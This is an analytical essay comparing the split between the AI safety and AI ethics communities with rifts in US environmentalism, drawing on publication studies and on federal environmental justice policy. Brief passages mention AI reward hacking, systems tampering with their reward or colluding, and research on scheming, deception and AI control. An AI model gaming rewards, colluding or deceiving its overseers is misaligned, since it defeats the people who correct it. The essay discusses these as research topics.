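# Rifts within other reform movements and what they show about the split between AI safety and AI ethics

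## The AI split and the questions to ask of other movements

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). People in AI safety worry mainly about loss of control over very capable systems and about catastrophes, up to human extinction. People in AI ethics worry mainly about injustice, bias, surveillance, the treatment of workers and other harms from AI already in use. Both communities think technology companies take too few precautions and want governments to regulate, but many members of each distrust the other.

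Reformers often quarrel among themselves. A reform movement consists of people and organisations trying to change a policy or practice through protest, lobbying, litigation or research. A rift is lasting distrust or separation between groups that share a broad cause. Environmentalists, climate campaigners, opponents of nuclear weapons, animal advocates and pandemic experts have all had rifts, most of them older than the one over AI. Before comparing the AI quarrel with those cases, we need to describe it fairly and estimate how much of it is real.

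### Separate origins

AI safety began largely outside the universities. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces it to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the mid-1990s on which a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky became prominent. Yudkowsky at first wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. By 2001 he was asking how to make it benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. His readers gathered on the web forum LessWrong, where people discussed human-level AI years before the topic was respectable. AI safety also grew out of effective altruism, a philosophy and social network with roots in Oxford that asks how to do the most good with limited means. Its leading thinkers reasoned that extinction would wipe out the good in all future lives, and by 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. The network's main funder,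 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had made AI risk an official focus in 2016. That same year, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast the philosophical worry as a set of engineering problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing what its designers wanted.

AI ethics took shape in the mid-2010s from research on fairness at universities and tech companies. It started from evidence about systems already in use, such as tools for criminal sentencing, face-analysis software that made more errors on some groups than on others, and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. It draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Since 2018 it has had two annual academic conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). One of its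 best-known researchers, Timnit Gebru, lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models.

### The quarrel in public

In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who had just taken leave to work on safety at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says the remark is overly pointed but has more truth in it than one might wish.

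Two open letters made the distrust plain to outsiders in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed its letter. The Center for AI Safety then published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

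Both letters came from the safety side. People in AI ethics replied, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), that the pause letter dwelt on speculative dangers and passed over harm the industry was already doing. Some critics also saw a commercial motive, since a firm that describes its product as a threat to humanity advertises the product's power and may draw regulators' attention away from copyright, surveillance and pay. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent figure in AI ethics, dismissed extinction risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he thought a takeover by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that those needed urgent attention too.

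Much of the dispute rests on the claim that AI safety is a distraction: attention, money and talent are limited, so whatever goes to extinction risk is taken from work on present harms. Häggström, who says his sympathies lie with safety, expected each side to accuse the other of this, but found that the calls for the other side to step aside came overwhelmingly from ethics. That asymmetry is real as far as it goes, but a community that already has the attention has little reason to ask anyone else to step aside. Bristow and colleagues also record other grievances from the ethics side, including that safety people have dismissed its concerns as "pet issues" or as a fight over status.

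Interest in one field might crowd out interest in the other, or it might raise interest in AI's social effects generally and so help both. Häggström cites two early empirical tests. One tracked several measures of attention to and resources for AI ethics through 2023, after the letters, and found a substantial net rise, though it cannot separate the effect of the letters from everything else that happened in AI that year. The other was an experiment in which people who first read about safety concerns became more willing to support action on ethics problems, but it measured attitudes rather than budgets. Together, the tests make the distraction claim less certain than its supporters assume, and leave it open for the years since.

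### What the publication record shows

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the split through co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that matched a keyword but were about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

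The central measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Treat each author as a point and join two authors with a tie if they have written a paper together. Let SS be the ties between two safety authors, EE the ties between two ethics authors and SE the ties across the divide. Then

homophily = (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE).

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-authorship ties fell inside a camp. By camp, 73.5% of the ties involving a safety author stayed inside safety, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author stayed inside ethics. With two camps of roughly equal weight, about half of all ties would fall inside a camp if people chose co-authors without regard to camp, so 83.1% is well above chance.

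It is less clear which authors the 83.1% figure describes. The three percentages fit the formula above, which allows for only two camps. But Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of the authors in the network, which includes only those with two or more papers, as mixed. The calculation seems either to have left these people out or to have assigned each of them to a camp. If it left them out, 83.1% describes only the half of the field that is committed to one camp.

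Roytburg and Miller also looked for people who connect the two fields. A chain of co-authors usually links a safety author to an ethics author, and 58.0% of the shortest chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, while 88.1% ran through the top 5%. (Their abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.) They conclude that a few brokers hold the two fields together. But when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, 52.9% of the chains still ran through the top 1% and 86.4% through the top 5%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how co-authorship in AI works, with a few prolific people connecting nearly everyone, and would exist without any rift.

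Their evidence on distance is similarly mixed. Paths of five steps or fewer along the network connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% with random labels, so the gap between the camps is measurable. But such paths connected only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs, so at that range ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

Keyword sorting limits all of these results. In a trial on 225 papers that people had labelled by hand, the keywords identified 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model corrected most of these errors, agreeing with human readers more than nine times in ten on which papers belonged. Keywords still determined which side a paper was assigned to, however. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, though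 the two words often name the same work. Co-authorship also shows only who writes with whom, not who reads or dislikes whom, and Roytburg and Miller give no comparison with another pair of neighbouring specialisms, where people also mostly write with others in their own field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what the fields of AI ethics and AI safety study. For ethics, they collected all 1,770 papers published at FAccT and AIES up to July 2025. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they collected 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from the output of 35 laboratories and some individuals. One of the two researchers then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies.

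Some problems appeared almost entirely in one side's papers. Only the ethics papers dealt much with management by algorithm at work, unequal environmental harm, data collection without consent, or the lack of any appeal against an automated decision, and only the safety papers dealt much with systems that tamper with their own reward signals, improve themselves or collude with each other. The two sides also used different methods. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in the design of a system, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of AI models, a method ethics researchers had not adopted.

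Seven kinds of risk appeared in both the safety and the ethics papers, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use. The two fields did not always care about these risks for the same reasons. For example, ethics researchers want a model's decisions explained so that someone can be held to account after a failure, while safety researchers want the explanation in order to prevent the failure. The language of the two collections has also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. Because they sorted papers by source before comparing them, their study can measure how far two predefined groups overlap, but not whether the papers would be better divided into three groups or treated as one.

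Meanwhile, the balance between the fields has shifted. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with a narrower definition of safety than Roytburg and Miller's. Safety rose from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025 by growing at the big machine-learning conferences, not because ethics had retreated to its own. Silva, who writes as a critic of AI safety, also found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics abstracts. Yet little of the safety research at these conferences was about the catastrophes that divide the camps in public. Only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about the control of AI, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. Most of the rest concerned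 how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave.

### Who is on each side

Critics in AI ethics often say that people in AI safety are mostly well-educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, and that this limits what they can see. They are alleging a demographic line, meaning a difference in race, sex, class or nationality between the two sides of a rift. Good figures on this are scarce, and none of the three publication studies recorded authors' demographics.

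The nearest evidence is older and indirect. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) used software to estimate the sex and ethnicity of machine-learning authors, and found that women, and Black and Hispanic authors, were more likely than others to work on the social side of the subject. This supports half of the charge by suggesting that AI ethics draws more on groups that are rare in the wider field. But the comparison is with machine learning as a whole, not with AI safety. AI ethics research can be narrow too. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) found that 84% of 128 papers at the FAccT conference from 2018 to 2022 relied on Western participants alone, though this figure does not describe the researchers themselves.

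A status line is a difference in money, credentials, access to officials or public standing. The evidence here is somewhat better, and much of it suggests that safety has the advantage. Justen, whose employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, puts that funder's spending on AI risk at more than $530 million since 2016. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety has about 1,100 full-time staff, up from 400 three years earlier. Neither source gives a matching figure for ethics, so a ratio can't be calculated. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers across both fields and interviewed 17. One interviewee, who works on governance, said of a conference meant for everyone that "the safety groups have money and presence".

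Other kinds of standing are divided differently between the two camps. AI ethics had its own peer-reviewed conferences when safety researchers were still publishing on forums and company websites, and its ideas shaped the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the White House released in 2022. According to Justen, neither camp held power in the Trump White House at the end of 2025, and the administration's allies attacked both. Demography and status can also interact within a single career. A woman in a theoretical research group told Bo and colleagues that she avoided studies with human participants because her peers would see them as "woman" research.

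### The objection that there are not two camps

Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp picture is false and harmful. They point out that there are many more groups, including security professionals, open-source developers, people in poorer countries and the "accelerationists" who want AI built faster. Opinions on how soon powerful AI will come, on open models or on corporate power do not divide neatly into "ethics" and "safety". People who take runaway AI seriously, and people who do not, are found on the political left and right and in many demographic groups. Bristow and colleagues warn that repeating the story of two tribes could make it come true, and they cite climate and pandemic policy as fields where division weakened the collective response.

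The large share of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's data supports them. The survey by Bo and colleagues gives weaker support. In it, 77 of 93 respondents identified with more than one research area, but the areas were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative, and the team recruited mainly at a conference for people interested in both fields.

Bristow and colleagues still treat the disagreement as real, and trace it at root to different estimates of probability. Most people in safety expect that continued progress will eventually yield autonomous systems nobody can control, while most people in ethics consider this negligible or impossible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values. Safety work tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics work gives priority to those who now carry the heaviest burdens.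 These disagreements would remain even if the two communities had identical members and equal budgets. The evidence is most fairly read as showing two organised clusters, each with its own funders, meeting places and vocabulary, with many people in between. A rift can therefore exist between organisations and leading voices while much of the rank and file belongs to neither side.

The names of the camps are part of the dispute. If "safety" means only protection from extinction, Bristow and colleagues note, then a biased police algorithm is not a safety matter even for the person it gets arrested. Sociologists call this kind of dispute boundary work, in which a group tries to settle who counts as a legitimate expert or member. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see it in arguments over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and over which problems deserve funding. Some people in safety have dismissed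 ethics research as non-technical, while some in ethics use the acronym TESCREAL to tie AI safety to a bundle of futurist ideologies that they trace back to eugenics, which places the rival camp outside respectable scholarship.

### Four questions and a scale

Four questions make the rifts of different movements comparable.

1. Who parted from whom? The answer should name organisations and people, since "the movement" rarely splits as a whole.
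2. Along which lines? A demographic line and a status line may coincide, as when the poorer organisations are also the less white ones, but either can occur alone.
3. Over what substantive dispute? Some disagreements about facts, values or tactics would outlast any change in who holds the money and the posts. Others would not.
4. What became of it?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four modes of engagement, which are ways a researcher might respond to the AI split. Applied to whole groups over time, these modes describe four states of a rift and can serve as a scale for the last question.

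| State | What the two sides do | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | Try to discredit each other | Whittaker calls extinction risk a ghost story |
| Disengagement | Avoid each other and the points in dispute | A speaker meets a question about bias with a plea to stick to the technical work |
| Coexistence | Share venues or coalitions but keep separate agendas | A conference puts fairness and alignment on parallel panels that never meet |
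| Bridging | Work together on a common problem and keep their disagreements in view | An open letter asks for legal protection for independent testers of AI |

A rift can skip steps on this scale or move back down it, and a quieter state is not always healthier. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that careful confrontation can expose assumptions and power imbalances that would go unchallenged if both sides stayed politely silent, and that coexistence can look like unity while both fields neglect problems they share. Two movements may also be in different states in different places at the same time.

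That is roughly the position in AI. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds an annual conference expressly for both communities, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count it as a bridging effort. Roytburg and Miller observe that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics on separate tracks, and one researcher told Bo and colleagues that the bridging "didn't quite work this year". Coexistence is therefore the better description of relations in research, though confrontation continues in public argument. Silva's paper, from November 2026, repeats the charge that AI safety has its intellectual roots in eugenics.

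## Repair by hiring and by widening the mission

In 1990 environmental justice activists, who oppose the extra pollution that poor and non-white communities live with, published a letter accusing the large US conservation groups of shutting out people of colour. The groups could respond by changing who worked for them, changing what they campaigned for, or agreeing joint positions with their critics. A group can do any one of these without the others. For example, it can hire more people of colour and still campaign only for wilderness, or take up social causes without negotiating with the organisations that complained.

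Most early responses combined some hiring with some new campaigns. About twenty years after the letter, the magazine High Country News asked the groups what they had done. The Sierra Club had hired its first environmental justice organiser in 1992 and by then had 12, recruited from the communities where they worked. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had added environmental justice to its mission statement. The National Audubon Society had opened eight centres in urban communities, and a staff committee at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) had sponsored 29 small environmental justice projects since 2004. The National Parks Conservation Association had started a cultural diversity programme in 1996 and ended it in 2003.

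The groups were describing themselves and presumably chose their best examples, but even these efforts were small for organisations of their size. The Sierra Club's 12 organisers were about 3% of a staff of more than 350, and EDF's revenue in 2008 was about $135 million.

### Who works there

*Race, Diversity, and Transparency in Environmental Organizations*, by the Yale professor Dorceta Taylor, covers hiring over the longest period, citing an informal survey from 1990 and Taylor's own larger study from 2015. Green 2.0, a campaign launched in 2013 to make environmental organisations more diverse, provides later figures from the staff data it requests from the big ones every year. Philanthropy News Digest summarised the campaign's results for 2022, and Bravender (2023), in *Green groups' diversity push stalls in key areas*, reported those for 2023. In its *2024 Transparency Report* (2024),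 Green 2.0 announced a fall for the first time.

| Year | Who was counted | People of colour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Environmental nonprofits, informal survey | About 1.9% of the workforce | Taylor |
| 2015 | 324 environmental organisations | About 16% of the workforce | Taylor |
| 2022 | 64 nonprofits | 36.5% of full-time staff | Philanthropy News Digest |
| 2023 | 73 nonprofits | 38.2% of full-time staff | Bravender |
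| 2024 | 80 nonprofits, with the trend taken from those that had reported in all eight years | "Down 9%" | Green 2.0 |

The share appears to have more than doubled between 2015 and 2022, but the two figures describe different organisations. Green 2.0 mostly approaches large and prominent groups, which choose whether to answer. Few environmental organisations publish such data. Taylor cites a 2018 study of 12,054 of them in which only 3.7% had done so on GuideStar, a public database of nonprofits. Groups that publish the racial makeup of their staff have probably tried harder than the rest to change it.

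Green 2.0's respondents also don't clearly represent one side of the old quarrel. GreenLatinos supplied data in 2024, while the Indigenous Environmental Network and the Climate Justice Alliance, both on the environmental justice side, did not. According to Bravender's separate figures for the large groups, white people made up 58% of full-time staff at both the Sierra Club and NRDC in 2023, 70% at EDF, 73% at Audubon and 76% at the Nature Conservancy.

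Some of the growth was real. According to The Washington Informer, the groups reported hiring an average of 22 people of colour each between 2017 and 2023, but an average of only one each in 2023.

The 2024 fall is harder to interpret because Green 2.0 does not specify whether "9%" is relative or in percentage points. From 38.2%, a relative fall of 9% would leave about 35%, and a fall of nine points would leave about 29%. Green 2.0 seems to count in points, because in the same report it gives the fall in the share of Hispanic heads of organisations as "2%" in a year. According to Axios' *Anti-DEI efforts apparently hurting environmental sector*, Hispanic people were 5.3% of the heads at 73 groups the year before, or about four people, so a relative fall of 2% would be less than a tenth of one person.

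The figure is therefore more likely to be in percentage points, but a nine-point fall in one year would be very large. If the number of white staff had stayed the same, a third of the staff of colour would have had to leave and not be replaced. Green 2.0 also describes the new level as similar to those of 2020 and 2021, and the published share for 2021 was 33%, which lies between the levels that the two readings imply. The trend may not have started from 38.2%, because it leaves out every group that missed a year. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, and part of the fall may come from changes in the records, for instance if more groups had no data on some of their staff.

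Even the claim that this was the "first decline" depends on which groups are in the sample. Mother Jones' *The Green Movement Has a Diversity Problem. And It’s Getting Worse* (2019) covered Green 2.0's second report card, which found that full-time staff became slightly less diverse from 2017 to 2018. The report card also showed the share of people of colour among senior staff at foundations dropping from 33% to 4% in a single year, with no explanation. That drop most likely reflects which foundations responded.

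People of colour remain scarcer in the most powerful posts, especially at the foundations that fund the movement. Inside Philanthropy's *Green Funders Show Improvement on Diversity* (2023) reported that they made up 47.1% of full-time staff at the foundations that gave Green 2.0 data in 2023, but 24% of heads and 23.5% of board members. That year 26 of 50 foundations gave no data, which Green 2.0's director, Andrés Jimenez, attributed to their having "the checkbook". The next year 32 of 48 declined. Hiring has therefore changed the racial makeup of the staff much more than it has changed who controls the money.

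Jimenez told Axios that keeping people of colour is even harder than recruiting them, because new employees look around and see nobody like themselves. He also thought the political backlash against diversity programmes had slowed hiring. Both explanations are plausible, but Green 2.0's figures don't test either of them, and they don't measure trust. A conservation group could have a fully representative staff and still be on the opposite side of a lawsuit from the communities it wants to help.

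### Agreeing on policy

Carbon trading led to such a lawsuit. Under a trading scheme, the government caps total emissions and issues permits up to the cap, and companies can buy and sell the permits. Suppose two refineries each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the government gives each 80 one-tonne permits. The first refinery can cut emissions for $10 a tonne, the second for $50. If each had to cut 20 tonnes, they would pay $1,200 in total. With trading, the first cuts 40 tonnes for $400 and sells its 20 spare permits to the second, which cuts nothing.

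The climate benefits equally either way, because carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted. This is the case for trading, which EDF had championed for years. But refineries also emit soot and nitrogen oxides, which harm the people nearby, and those people are often poor and not white. In the example, the policy works as designed, but the second refinery's neighbours breathe the same air as before. Offsets, which let a company pay for a cut somewhere else, can make this inequality worse.

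Some environmentalists outside the environmental justice movement shared the objection, so the dispute did not simply follow the demographic line. Brent Blackwelder, the retired president of Friends of the Earth, told High Country News that the group opposed the climate bill then before Congress because it "perpetuates toxic hot spots" and let polluters "buy indulgences".

In California the dispute reached the courts. A 2006 state law sponsored by EDF and NRDC required emissions to return to their 1990 level by 2020, and the state's Air Resources Board made carbon trading part of its plan. In 2009 the Association of Irritated Residents, a group from the San Joaquin Valley, and other environmental justice organisations sued the board. In 2011 a judge ruled that the board had not properly analysed the alternatives to trading. The board wrote a longer analysis, approved the plan again and went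 ahead with trading.

By then the large groups had been hiring organisers and running diversity programmes for nearly two decades, but these efforts could not settle whether a refinery should be allowed to pay instead of cutting pollution locally. A more diverse EDF might have noticed the problem earlier or given it more weight, but it would still have had to choose between the cheapest national reduction and a guaranteed reduction in particular neighbourhoods.

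The Equitable and Just National Climate Platform, published in July 2019, was an attempt to work out such choices together. Environmental justice organisations, including WE ACT for Environmental Justice and the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice, wrote it with national groups such as the Center for American Progress, NRDC and the Sierra Club. In California, by contrast, environmental justice groups had ended up fighting a plan in court after a state agency had adopted it. The platform treated reducing local pollution as part of climate policy, alongside cutting national greenhouse gas emissions.

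On the four-state scale, at least the organisations that took part moved from confrontation to bridging. But a platform is much easier to agree on than a law. It allocates no permits and sets no limit for any one refinery, so an organisation could sign it in good faith and still fall out with the other signatories over the next trading bill.

More recent coalitions have taken joint positions on legislation. America the Beautiful for All, founded in 2022 to link conservation, health and justice, has more than 300 members. In *132 Organizations Oppose the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the coalition asked Congress not to rush through a bill on development permits, and to reject it unless its most controversial parts were removed. Opposing a bill together takes less agreement than designing one, but it commits the signatories to a position that their members and funders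 can see.

### What the group campaigns for

The Sierra Club had argued about its purpose long before 1990. Taylor recounts that when the club discussed admitting people of colour around the end of the 1950s, Bestor Robinson, an attorney and former director, objected that "this is not an integration club; this is a conservation club". Many members agreed with him that conservation and social justice were separate matters.

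Sixty years later the club's leaders took nearly the opposite view. Donations surged during Donald Trump's first term, which began in 2017, and the leaders used the money to expand into racial justice, labour rights, gay rights and immigrant rights. In November 2025 the *New York Times* published an investigation of what followed. The law professor Jonathan Zasloff quotes it at length in *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* on Legal Planet.

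The *Times* concluded that the club had caused its own decline. The paper reported that by 2022 the club had exhausted its finances and split its coalition. An internal budget document showed that labour costs doubled between 2016 and 2024 because of higher salaries, health care and extra hiring. In August 2025 the club had 1.5 million "champions", its term for a broad group that includes casual supporters, about 60% fewer than at the 2019 peak. Dues-paying members had fallen by 27% since the start of 2021. In June 2025 a group of managers wrote to the leadership that the club was "in a downward spiral".

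According to the investigation, the club's 2019 budget assigned the equivalent of 108 full-time employees to a "national equity investment". Jim Dougherty, a director, objected that only two employees were working to defend the Arctic refuge from Trump. No other director agreed, and the budget passed. Most of the 108 were existing employees whose duties had changed, so the figure reflects a change in priorities much more than a new expense. Dougherty was also comparing a programme that ran across the whole organisation with a single campaign, which makes the contrast sound starker than it was.

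The club's leaders stand by the wider mission. They told the *Times* that the club lost champions because it cut back its efforts to recruit casual supporters in 2023, but that can explain only part of the loss, since most of the decline came earlier. Loren Blackford, who led the club by then, also said that it had not had the same direct "Trump bump" as in Trump's first administration. The number of champions fell in the month after the 2024 election.

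Zasloff blames the club's internal politics. In this account, progressive organisations tend to have liberal founders and younger staff further to the left. When people who share a cause talk mainly to each other, they compete to show commitment, and the group drifts towards positions more extreme than most members first held. Psychologists call this group polarization. Zasloff thinks liberals in the club found it hard to resist a new focus on diversity because they too believed in racial justice. The club's guide to inclusive language, which warned staff against words such as "vibrant" and "Americans", fits this account. But the *Times* passages that Zasloff quotes contain little about how the board and staff reached their decisions, so polarization is an inference from the outcome.

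Some of Zasloff's readers disagreed. One thought polarization was irrelevant and blamed a loss of focus, saying the staff could instead have pushed for bolder energy policy or built a strong environmental justice programme. A former outings leader recalled that, after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, messages to participants had to begin with a statement on racial injustice, which was often longer than the message itself. A current member called the *Times* article simplistic and pointed to the club's chapters in every state, where volunteers still work on clean water, wildlife and pollution. These blog comments show a range of opinion among people who know the club, but not how common each view is.

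### Mission, money or management

The timing suggests that the wider mission may have caused the decline, but there are other possible causes. The count of champions peaked in 2019, the year of the equity budget, and fell as the club took more positions outside conservation. But the pandemic began in 2020, and Trump left office in January 2021, the month from which the 27% fall in dues-paying members is measured. Groups that raise money by opposing a president should expect to lose some of that money when the president leaves office.

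If Trump's absence had been the club's only problem, support should have recovered after he won the election in November 2024. It did not, which counts against the simplest version of the political explanation. But this doesn't show that the wider mission was the cause, because the club had cut back its recruitment of casual supporters the year before and was short of money. Donors may also have been more tired, or more discouraged, in 2024 than in 2016.

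Spending is a separate cause. Doubling labour costs would strain even a club with a steady membership, and higher pay and health costs have no obvious connection with racial justice. Zasloff notes that Ben Jealous, the executive director who left in 2025, paid senior staff more than $300,000. The wider mission may still have cost the club money by driving supporters away or by requiring some of the extra hiring. Estimating how much would require knowing why members left, but the published counts show only when they left.

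Zasloff also does not compare the Sierra Club with NRDC, which put environmental justice in its mission statement many years earlier and had the same share of white full-time staff in 2023. NRDC's membership and accounts over the same period would help to show whether a broader purpose and a more diverse staff are enough to cause a crisis.

The Sierra Club is also an imperfect test of what its critics wanted in 1990. By Taylor's account, the activists behind the letter asked the large groups to hire more people of colour and to collaborate with their communities. The club met that demand fairly directly when it employed organisers to work on local pollution, like the 12 it had around 2010, but not when it produced a language guide or took positions on gay rights and immigration.

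## Institutionalization: environmental justice in US federal policy

Environmental justice activists also took their case to the federal government, without waiting for the conservation groups to change. Over three decades they won offices, an advisory council, presidential orders and a grant programme of about $3 billion. Institutionalization means turning a movement's demands into offices, rules, budgets and legal duties.

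Institutionalization could help heal a rift. If an agency has money to clean up the air around refineries, national groups that want a strong agency and local groups that want clean air both have a reason to defend the agency. But institutionalization could also leave the rift unchanged. A community group that can apply directly to the federal government no longer needs a national group to speak for it, and the two can keep distrusting each other while dealing with the same officials.

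### The equity office and the 1994 order

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes most federal pollution rules, set up an Office of Environmental Equity in 1992. A year later it created the National Environmental Justice Advisory Council, whose members included activists and people from industry, universities, and state and tribal governments. The agency did not have to follow the council's advice.

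In February 1994 President Bill Clinton signed *Executive Order 12898*, which directed each federal agency to make environmental justice "part of its mission" by identifying and addressing disproportionate harm to the health and environment of minority and low-income populations. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and any later president can revoke it.

Agencies had to carry out this duty only "to the greatest extent practicable and permitted by law", and had to address the harms only "as appropriate". The order set no limit on pollution and blocked no permits. Under its last section, the order was meant only to improve the internal management of the executive branch and created no rights, so the neighbours of a refinery could not sue an agency for ignoring it.

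The order did have some indirect legal force. A separate statute requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and many agencies began to include environmental justice in those studies. In 2004, in a case about a new runway at Boston's airport, a federal appeals court held that judges could review whether an agency's environmental justice analysis was reasonable. A careless analysis could therefore delay a project, but an agency could still go ahead after a careful analysis found a heavy burden on a poor neighbourhood.

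### What the evaluations found

Ten years after the order, EPA's inspector general reported that the agency had not worked out which communities the order covered or what "disproportionately" meant. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed how EPA had drafted three clean-air rules and found that it had generally given environmental justice little attention.

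*Failed Promises* (2015), a volume edited by the political scientist David Konisky, was the first systematic academic evaluation of federal environmental justice policy. The contributors examined permits, rule-making, public participation, enforcement and court cases. They asked who bears the pollution, who gets a say in decisions, and whether the government punishes violations equally everywhere. Together, their studies suggest that the federal government largely failed to deliver what it promised, despite new efforts under President Barack Obama.

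Konisky had tested part of this in a 2009 study of state enforcement. States carry out most inspections and impose most penalties under federal pollution laws, so if federal policy was working, enforcement should have risen in poor and minority counties once the policy began. Konisky found little sign that it had. The test is demanding because the 1994 order bound only federal agencies, but states did most of the work that residents would have noticed.

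Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 offered another route, since it forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money, including state environmental agencies. EPA's regulations extended the ban to policies with discriminatory effects, even if nobody intended them. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private citizens could not sue to enforce such rules, which left complaints to EPA as the main option. The US Commission on Civil Rights reported in 2016 that EPA had never made a formal finding of discrimination or withdrawn money from a recipient.

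Yet the racial gap in exposure to pollution shrank. In *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?*, the economists Janet Currie, John Voorheis and Reed Walker (2023) combined census records with satellite-based estimates of fine soot. They attributed more than 60% of the narrowing between Black and white Americans since 2000 to the Clean Air Act. Its national limits force the dirtiest areas to clean up, and Black Americans were more likely to live in those areas. On this measure, the most effective federal policy for environmental justice was an ordinary pollution law of the kind the large conservation groups had always supported. But a law that lowers a region's average pollution can still leave a neighbourhood next to a refinery badly polluted, which was the activists' original complaint.

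### Justice40 and the block grants

President Joe Biden went further than Clinton. In January 2021 he signed an order that set up Justice40, a goal that 40% of the overall benefits of certain federal investments, in areas such as clean energy, transport and water, should reach disadvantaged communities. The goal was weaker than it sounds because it counted benefits, which are harder to track than dollars, and because the administration's map of disadvantaged communities covered more than a third of the country's census tracts, so 40% was not far above a proportional share. Officials also left race out of the map's criteria, which annoyed many activists.

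The 2021 order created a second advisory council, for the White House. That May, the council listed carbon markets, carbon capture and nuclear power among the projects that would not benefit communities. Some large environmental groups supported one or more of these. The council gave the argument over carbon trading an official forum but did not bring it closer to resolution.

In 2022 the movement won firmer federal support when Congress wrote it into law. The Inflation Reduction Act added a section to the Clean Air Act that authorised roughly $3 billion for projects benefiting disadvantaged communities, including $2.8 billion for grants. Community nonprofits, tribes, local governments and universities were eligible. EPA chose from 2,700 applications, and the grants were to help 349 communities (EHN, *Lawsuit seeks to revive $3bn fund for climate-hit communities*). One award was $20 million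 for a shelter in Jackson, Mississippi, with its own electricity and clean drinking water for use in disasters (Mahoney, 2026, *Trump Ordered to Release Billions in Climate Grants Meant for Black Communities*).

The federal bureaucracy also grew. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New report suggests DOJ to continue actively pursuing environmental justice focused enforcement* records that in 2022 the Justice Department opened an environmental justice office and EPA opened a larger one that also handled civil rights. In April 2023 Biden signed another order, in which the White House promised to "build upon and strengthen" the 1994 commitment. The order called for agencies to produce strategic plans and regular assessments, but it was still an executive order rather than a statute.

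### The reversal

President Donald Trump revoked the orders over two days. On 20 January 2025, *Unleashing American Energy* revoked both of Biden's orders, ending Justice40, and required agencies to pause spending under the Inflation Reduction Act. In a second order that day, Trump told agencies to close environmental justice offices and end "equity-related" grants. On 21 January he revoked Clinton's order through Executive Order 14173, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025). APTA, the American public transport association, describes the orders revoked by 14173 as concerned with diversity and equal employment. The administration thus repealed environmental justice orders first as climate policy and then as diversity policy.

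EPA put 168 environmental justice employees on leave in February 2025, and in March it announced it would close the environmental justice offices at its headquarters and in all ten regions. By then it had already ended its environmental justice grants. According to *The Sustainability Institute v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina, 2026), EPA official Travis Voyles reviewed the agency's grant programmes on 25 February and decided to end the environmental justice programme "for policy reasons". Staff were told by email that evening to terminate the grants and pay the final invoices.

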